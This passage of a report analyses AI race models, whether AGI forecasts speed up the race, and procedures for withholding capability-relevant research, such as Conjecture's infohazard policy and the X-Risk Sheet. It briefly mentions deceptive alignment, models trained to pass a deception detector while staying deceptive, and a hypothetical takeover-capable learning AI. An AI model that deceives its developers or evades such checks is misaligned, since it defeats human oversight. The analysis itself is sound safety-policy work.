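leader's chance of winning = *a*^*d* / (*a*^*d* + *b*^*d*),

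where *a* and *b* are the two capabilities and *d* is decisiveness. If the leader is twice as capable, its chance is 50 per cent when *d* is 0, 67 per cent when *d* is 1 and 97 per cent when *d* is 5.

When decisiveness is low, luck matters so much that neither competitor gains enough from cutting corners, and the race is safe in all three conditions. As decisiveness rises, the danger almost always increases. Private knowledge is the most dangerous condition at first, because a competitor that can't see its rival's capability may wrongly believe it is behind. Public knowledge becomes the most dangerous only in highly decisive races, where competitors who know they are close will take large risks for a small edge.

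In an earlier model, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman assumed that the more capable competitor always wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop both assumptions. They find that when the loser's conduct also affects the risk, the expected danger rises, because each competitor gains less from its own caution and so takes less care. The loser has more reason to be careful, but this effect is weaker.

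Whether AI development is highly decisive is disputed. The largest spender will usually win if progress comes mainly from computing power, and public knowledge could then be dangerous. But if progress depends on an unexpected idea, as Byrnes believes, a small group could overtake the leader, and openness about capabilities is better under the model.

The model applies directly to test results such as METR's, which show competitors where they stand. It fits timeline forecasts less well because it assumes that the two competitors and the prize are fixed. Aschenbrenner's essay may have had its effect by convincing people that the prize was enormous, and a forecast can also bring in new competitors. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

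### The forecasters' reply

Kokotajlo told Sun that the charge that *AI 2027* is a self-fulfilling prophecy keeps him up at night "a bit". He doubts the scenario makes much difference to AI companies' behaviour or fundraising, because he thinks they are rationalising what they already want to do and would cite something else without it. He also argues that people need to know where AI is heading in order to change course, and said he would feel silly keeping quiet about a cliff in case the bus driver accelerated.

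There is good evidence that developers already believed in fast progress. Kokotajlo calls it an open secret that many people at AI companies expect something like *AI 2027*, and says they are too busy making it happen to write about it. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and friend of Aschenbrenner's, told Goldman that *Situational Awareness* put into clear words what many AI researchers felt.

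The two defences partly conflict. A scenario that can change a vice-president's view of AI can presumably also change a pension fund manager's. Kokotajlo's position holds only if officials and the public had more to learn than investors did. The same assumption supports Christiano's estimate that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities exceed the harm from acceleration. This assumption is more plausible for the specialist investors who backed Mechanize than for the many others who copied Aschenbrenner's trades.

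Forecasters also can't control which part of a warning people act on. After the Manhattan Project recommendation, one participant in a forum discussion argued that AI safety advocates had spent years telling people that AGI was near and immensely powerful, so they should not be surprised when some people ignored the danger and tried to build it first. Another participant asked whether the advocates should have lied. This participant added that many had kept their beliefs to themselves, which probably hadn't helped, because people would notice AI's power anyway as it arrived.

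A forecaster's recommendations may therefore matter as much as the predicted date. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both wrote that AGI could arrive around 2027. Aschenbrenner urged the United States to stay ahead of China, partly to gain time for safety, while Kokotajlo's scenario showed a race ending in disaster. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* nevertheless includes the charge that both forecasts "hyperstition the race", meaning that they help create it by describing it. The charge is better supported against Aschenbrenner, who argued for winning the race and raised money to invest in it.

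## How researchers and organisations decide what to disclose

Authors have to decide what to disclose without agreement on how much publishing speeds up AI, so several researchers and companies have written procedures for making that decision.

### Conjecture's policy

Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) is the most detailed of these procedures. It covers information that could make AGI arrive sooner, but not information that would merely embarrass the company. It classifies every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. Whole groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or at another alignment organisation, may know about a private one. These levels mostly apply to projects because staff can keep track of a few secret projects more easily than a hundred secret ideas.

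Each secret or private project has an access document, which lists who knows about it and which facts they may share more widely. A coordinator knows every secret. Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, held this role. To bring someone new into a secret project, a member consults the project's leader and then tells everyone on the list, so that they can object. The coordinator settles objections and can refuse the newcomer even if nobody objects.

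Secrecy is the default at Conjecture, as under MIRI's 2018 rule. Any employee can ask to start a project as a secret, and the coordinator needs a good reason to refuse. All the members and the coordinator must agree before a secret project becomes private. Before a private project becomes public, all its members and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company must agree. Conjecture dismisses anyone who leaks on purpose, including executives, but it promised to be lenient about mistakes so that staff would report them quickly.

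Staff must presume that five kinds of information are hazardous:

1. Code that trains neural networks faster.
2. A new technique that trains them faster.
3. A specific new theory that leads to such a technique.
4. The fact that Conjecture has used a published technique to train networks faster.
5. The fact that Conjecture is interested in using one.

The last two give developers no new technical information. Conjecture included them because they draw attention to the technique, as OpenAI's announcement of o1 drew attention to reinforcement learning on chains of thought. Under this rule, an employee could do harm just by telling a friend at another AI company which old paper the team was trying.

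Conjecture used a short calculation to explain why it doesn't share secrets with all its staff. If each of *n* people independently keeps a secret with probability *p*, they all keep it with probability *p*ⁿ. Conjecture gave the results for 30 people, and the same formula gives them for five.

| Chance that each person keeps the secret | Chance that all 5 do | Chance that all 30 do |
|---|---|---|
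| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

Sharing information with five people who are each 95 per cent reliable is slightly safer than sharing it with 30 who are each 99 per cent reliable.

Independence means that one person's leak doesn't make another's more or less likely. This is doubtful among colleagues who use the same chat software and go to the same conferences. If their leaks tend to happen together, the chance that nobody leaks is higher than in the table. But the chance of a leak also grows over time. If each person has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the secret for one year, 30 people have only a 5 per cent chance of keeping it for ten.

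Readers of the policy worried mainly that it would be slow. One expected outside reviewers to take months over decisions that should take days, and suggested asking them to promise an answer within a month. The same reader thought the chief executive would struggle to plan strategy if nobody else knew all the secrets. Another pointed out that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it, because each of them can block its release.

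Conjecture also told its staff that access to a secret was not a sign of status. Millidge later complained about secrets as status symbols, which suggests that telling people otherwise may not be enough.

### The unilateralist's curse

A company's policy applies only to its employees. If researchers in several places have the same idea, the one most optimistic about its effects decides whether it becomes public. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse, and it worried Cotra. It can happen even if everyone is careful and well-meaning, because people can still misjudge an idea's effects.

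Suppose that publishing an idea would do one unit of net harm. Each person who knows the idea estimates its net effect, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one unit. Each person then has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publishing does more good than harm. The table shows how likely publication is under different rules, both for this idea and for one whose publication would bring one unit of net benefit.

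| People who know the idea | Harmful idea, anyone may publish | Harmful idea, majority must agree | Good idea, majority must agree | Good idea, everyone must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 84% | 84% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% | 97% | 42% |
| 15 | 93% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 7% |

If any one person may publish, a harmful idea will probably come out once five people know it. If everyone has to agree, as Conjecture requires, the most pessimistic person decides, and a group of 15 will nearly always suppress a good idea. A majority vote avoids both problems in this example, but it would work less well in practice because researchers who read the same forums tend to make the same mistakes.

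People can vote on whether to publish an idea only if they know who else has had it, and someone who has thought of a new architecture usually doesn't. They can still ask how many others have probably had the idea, and why none of them published it. The others may have judged it too dangerous, which is a reason for caution. They may also have tried it and found that it didn't work, as Millidge would expect, in which case publishing it does little harm.

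### Hobbhahn and Chan's test for interpretability papers

Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, recommend that authors decide case by case, comparing how much a finding helps alignment with how much it could help capabilities. A finding might improve a model directly or inspire a new design, as the work on induction heads did for H3. It could also give developers a tool that speeds up their experiments, for example by showing whether a model has learned a particular concept.

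Hobbhahn and Chan think basic insights into how neural networks work are the riskiest to publish, because they can change how developers design or train the networks. Methods for detecting something inside a model seem less risky, and finding another circuit of a familiar kind carries very little risk.

This comparison determines who should see the work. An author can send a private document to a few trusted people, post on an alignment forum, release a preprint or submit to a conference. Each option reaches more readers than the one before, but a smaller proportion of them care about alignment. A forum post can spread much further than its author planned if someone's thread about it goes viral. A risky finding should go only to the trusted few at first. This may lose little of the direct benefit for alignment, because most of it comes from a small community working on similar problems. Newcomers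 are worse off, though, because they rarely receive private documents.

The test has a weakness that Hobbhahn and Chan partly acknowledge. They think a finding's value for capabilities is probably proportional to its value for alignment. If that were exactly true, the ratio would be the same for every paper, and authors would have to compare total risk instead. The test is more useful for findings that depart from this pattern, which might include a method that detects deception but doesn't show how to improve the model. But publishing such a method could lead developers to train their models to pass it while leaving other kinds of deception in place.

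Neel Nanda and Stephen Casper, two of the researchers whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, suggested that if research is too harmful to publish, it is often better not to do it. Another contributor thought it might not be possible to avoid such research. They thought alignment probably requires understanding LLMs well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that anyone who understood them that well could probably make them much more capable. Alignment researchers would then need secure ways to share results across organisations, and the contributor thought they should start building these early.

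### The X-Risk Sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a form, the X-Risk Sheet, that authors can attach to a paper. Its 15 questions cover the work's effect on existential risk and the balance between safety and capabilities. Seven need written answers and the rest are tick boxes. In question 10, authors have to name a way in which their work "hastens general capabilities or the onset of x-risks". This wording makes it awkward to answer "none", although one of the completed examples, for a mathematical paper on power-seeking, is marked "N/A" there.

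Another example is for Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally. In answer to question 10, the researchers acknowledged that they had modified a popular software library to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently, and that this contributed to capabilities research. Other tools already gave similar speed-ups, so they thought their change gave developers almost no lead time and left the box for general capabilities unticked.

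*Representation Engineering*, a later paper, includes a completed sheet. The paper describes a way to read and control concepts such as honesty inside a language model. The researchers record the model's internal activity on pairs of texts, subtract one recording in each pair from the other, and find the direction in which these differences vary most. Pushing the activity along that direction can make the model more or less honest.

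In answer to the sheet's question about capabilities, *Representation Engineering* (2023) says that the method leaves the underlying model unchanged and only nudges its behaviour. Its answer to question 10 is that people "may become less concerned about deceptive alignment", in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals. Developers or countries might then race harder.

This risk is real, and the authors could have left it out, but it concerns only how people would react to the paper. The answer leaves out whether a company could use the same control to make a more reliable product. *HarmBench* (2024), which tests programs that search for prompts that make a model misbehave, comes closer to addressing that question. Its sheet warns that such programs could also find ordinary failures. Fixing those would make AI more reliable, which would give companies more reason to let it work on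 its own. By contrast, the sheet in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) concedes only that the work might help in the way any comprehensive model of society could.

Self-assessment can therefore get authors to name a specific risk, which critics can then examine. It is much less reliable for deciding whether to publish. Authors usually want their work to appear, they choose which risks to mention, and the form sets no level of risk at which they should hold the paper back. These forms also come from published papers, so we can't tell from them how often filling one in leads authors to withhold something.

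Authors could improve the process by asking someone outside the project to answer question 10. This would matter most for design forecasts, which can't be measured in the way Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. The tick boxes would not help much, because one covers any work that assists research on reasoning, planning or efficiency, so authors would tick it for almost every design forecast.

### Anthropic's review procedure

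Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three kinds. Capabilities research makes its models better at any sort of task, and Anthropic generally doesn't publish this work to avoid speeding up progress. "Alignment capabilities" research develops training methods such as RLHF, and "alignment science" studies whether those methods work.

A reader asked whether some of the alignment work should stay private too, since RLHF had made chatbots more useful and interpretability had influenced Hyena. An Anthropic employee replied that the company doesn't assume research in any area is safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of acceleration, and uses a formal "infohazard review procedure" for difficult cases. The employee thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic considers safe.

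*Core views on AI safety* doesn't mention this review. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can have a general rule for each kind of research and still examine individual papers. But outsiders don't know who carries out the review, how they weigh the risks or whether they have ever stopped a paper. Anthropic could probably reveal more without giving away secrets. Conjecture published its levels, its approval rules and its coordinator's powers, and left out only the details of its information security.

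### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | How it reduces the harm | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Private circle | Developers don't hear the idea unless someone leaks it | Newcomers and outside critics can't contribute |
| Delay | Developers get less lead time | Safety researchers have to wait too |
| Partial publication | Developers have more to work out for themselves | Readers can't fully check the result |
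| Outside review | One optimist can't decide alone | Reviews take time, and reviewers may leak |

Private circles work best for people who already have trusted colleagues. One alignment researcher suggested a website where authors choose who can read their work and readers sign a promise not to use it for capabilities research without permission. This would help independent researchers, but each new reader makes a leak more likely.

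The benefit of delaying publication depends on how soon others would find the idea. If they would find it in nine months, publishing after six gives developers the idea three months early. Waiting longer than nine months has no further benefit. An author rarely knows how long to wait, but can set a date to reconsider.

Researchers also have little to gain from waiting, since whoever publishes first usually gets the credit. The forum writer niplav and a co-author proposed paying researchers to keep dangerous ideas to themselves. A researcher would write a description of the idea and send a central organisation only its cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from the text but doesn't reveal it. If someone else later published the idea, the researcher would submit the original description. The organisation would compute its hash again, and a match would show that the researcher had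 already written the description.

The suggested payment is

*d* × *t* / *n* + *p* × √*d*,

where *d* is the danger of the idea, *t* is how long the researcher kept it secret, *n* is how many people found it, and *p* is the chance that someone else would have discovered it anyway. With a danger score of 4, three years of secrecy and *p* = 0.5, a sole discoverer would get 13 units. If three people had found the idea, each would get 5, so telling friends about it would not pay.

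The scheme, which niplav and the co-author named "Bad IDEA", might lead people to look for dangerous ideas to earn the money. A second version of the formula changes the last term to −(1 − *p*) × √*d*, which reduces the payment for ideas that nobody else was likely to find. They believed the scheme would do more good than harm for AI capabilities, but the reverse for biological research. They had spent only about six hours on it.

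Partial publication protects least when others can easily work out the missing part. OpenAI kept most of o1's training method secret, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

Outside review reduces the risk that a disclosure decision rests on the author's own optimism, but it also means more people know the idea. If five people know an idea and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping it secret, adding four equally reliable reviewers lowers the chance that nobody leaks it from 77 to 63 per cent. An organisation could limit how many people learn its secrets by using the same few reviewers for every decision, although those reviewers would then know many secrets.

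### Company rules in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had tightened its rules on publishing research (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). According to the report, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI must wait six months before publication, and researchers often have to convince several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing. One researcher said they could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer papers for general use now.

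These rules use two of the same remedies, delay and review, but the reported motive is commercial. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes the aim as keeping a competitive advantage. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the company also held back research that showed Google's own models performing worse and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A rule against speeding up AI gives no obvious reason to hide a poor result. Under Christiano's argument, officials and the public benefit from knowing what models can't do.

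Commercial secrecy can still slow down competitors. The head of the startup Iris.ai complained that DeepMind's restrictions would stifle innovation in AI. Someone who wants more time for safety research might see that as an advantage. But Google can use the unpublished methods in its own models immediately, so the most advanced systems may improve just as quickly.

Knowing who inside a company may use the information can help distinguish safety motives from commercial ones. Conjecture's policy kept secret projects from most of its own staff. Anthropic doesn't publish its capabilities research but uses it to improve its own models. It gives a safety reason for this policy, which also protects it from competitors. Outsiders would learn more about Anthropic's motives from a case in which it declined to use a discovery itself. A partial example is the first version of Claude, which Anthropic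 trained in spring 2022 and chose to use for safety research before offering it to the public.

Companies also control what outsiders may publish about their systems. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to publish reports on its models' risks, redacted to protect sensitive details such as its training methods. It also aims to have credible outside experts review these reports. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

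OpenAI described its own terms a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will each examine agreed parts of its work and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A redaction could hide a dangerous training method, a trade secret or an embarrassing mistake, and readers can't tell which. Evaluators could help by stating what kind of information the company removed and whether it would change their conclusions. Delaying publication is harder to justify for warnings than for methods. If an evaluator finds that a model already in use is unsafe, people remain exposed to it until the report comes out.

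A ban on criticising an employer does little to keep AI designs secret, but it could stop employees from warning the public about them. Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026) reports growing frustration among DeepMind employees in London over legal limits on what they may say. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), some contracts ban criticism of the company for life. Google replied that it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has already changed its contracts for new employees.

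### Applying the procedures to one forecast

Suppose a researcher predicts that the first AI capable of taking control from humans will be an LLM that keeps learning after release. It will store its recent experiences, replay the important ones and use them to adjust its weights. The researcher's draft has three parts:

- **The forecast:** an argument for why developers will build this kind of system.
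- **The replay rule:** a new way to choose which experiences to replay, with a small experiment in which it worked.
- **The drift test:** a way to check whether the system's goals change as it learns.

The researcher starts by searching the literature privately. Herd has already published a similar idea, and DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing network learned by replaying stored experiences. The forecast would therefore give developers little lead time, but the replay rule seems to be new.

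Under Conjecture's policy, the replay rule would start as a secret known to a few people, because it could plausibly advance capabilities. The researcher should not even say that a rule of this kind had worked. Hobbhahn and Chan's test also favours sending the rule only to trusted colleagues. Millidge would probably let the researcher publish everything, since a small experiment is not evidence that the rule works at scale.

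A colleague then answers question 10 of the X-Risk Sheet and notices that the drift test also scores how much the system remembers, so developers could use it to compare memory designs. The researcher removes that score.

The speed-up formula allows a rough comparison of the loss and benefit from publishing. All the inputs below are invented. If there are 300 alignment researchers, bringing AGI forward by one day means losing 300 person-days of their work. The benefit is the research time that publication would save them.

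| | Forecast | Replay rule | Drift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance it is right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance publication leads a capable team to test it | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Lead time | 2 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| Share of progress governed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Expected speed-up | 0.15 days | 2.7 days | 0.3 days |
| Loss | 45 person-days | 810 person-days | 90 person-days |
| Benefit | 100 person-days | 150 person-days | 300 person-days |

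On these numbers, the researcher should publish the forecast and the drift test but withhold the replay rule. The decision on the replay rule depends heavily on the chance that a capable team will test it. If that chance is 5 per cent instead of 30, the loss falls to 135 person-days and publishing becomes slightly better than withholding. The researcher could ask three trusted people to estimate the chance separately and use the median, so that one person's optimism doesn't determine the decision.

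The three parts also affect one another. A company that took the forecast seriously could look for a replay rule itself, and AI agents could make that search easy. Publishing the forecast could therefore give away part of what the researcher wants to withhold, and may do more harm than the table suggests.

A safer choice is to publish the drift test first. It assumes only that an AI will keep learning after release, which Herd and Byrnes have both discussed in public, and it provides more than half of the total benefit. The researcher can show the forecast to a few colleagues and review the replay rule every six months. If another team publishes a similar rule, the researcher can release the rest because there is little left to protect.
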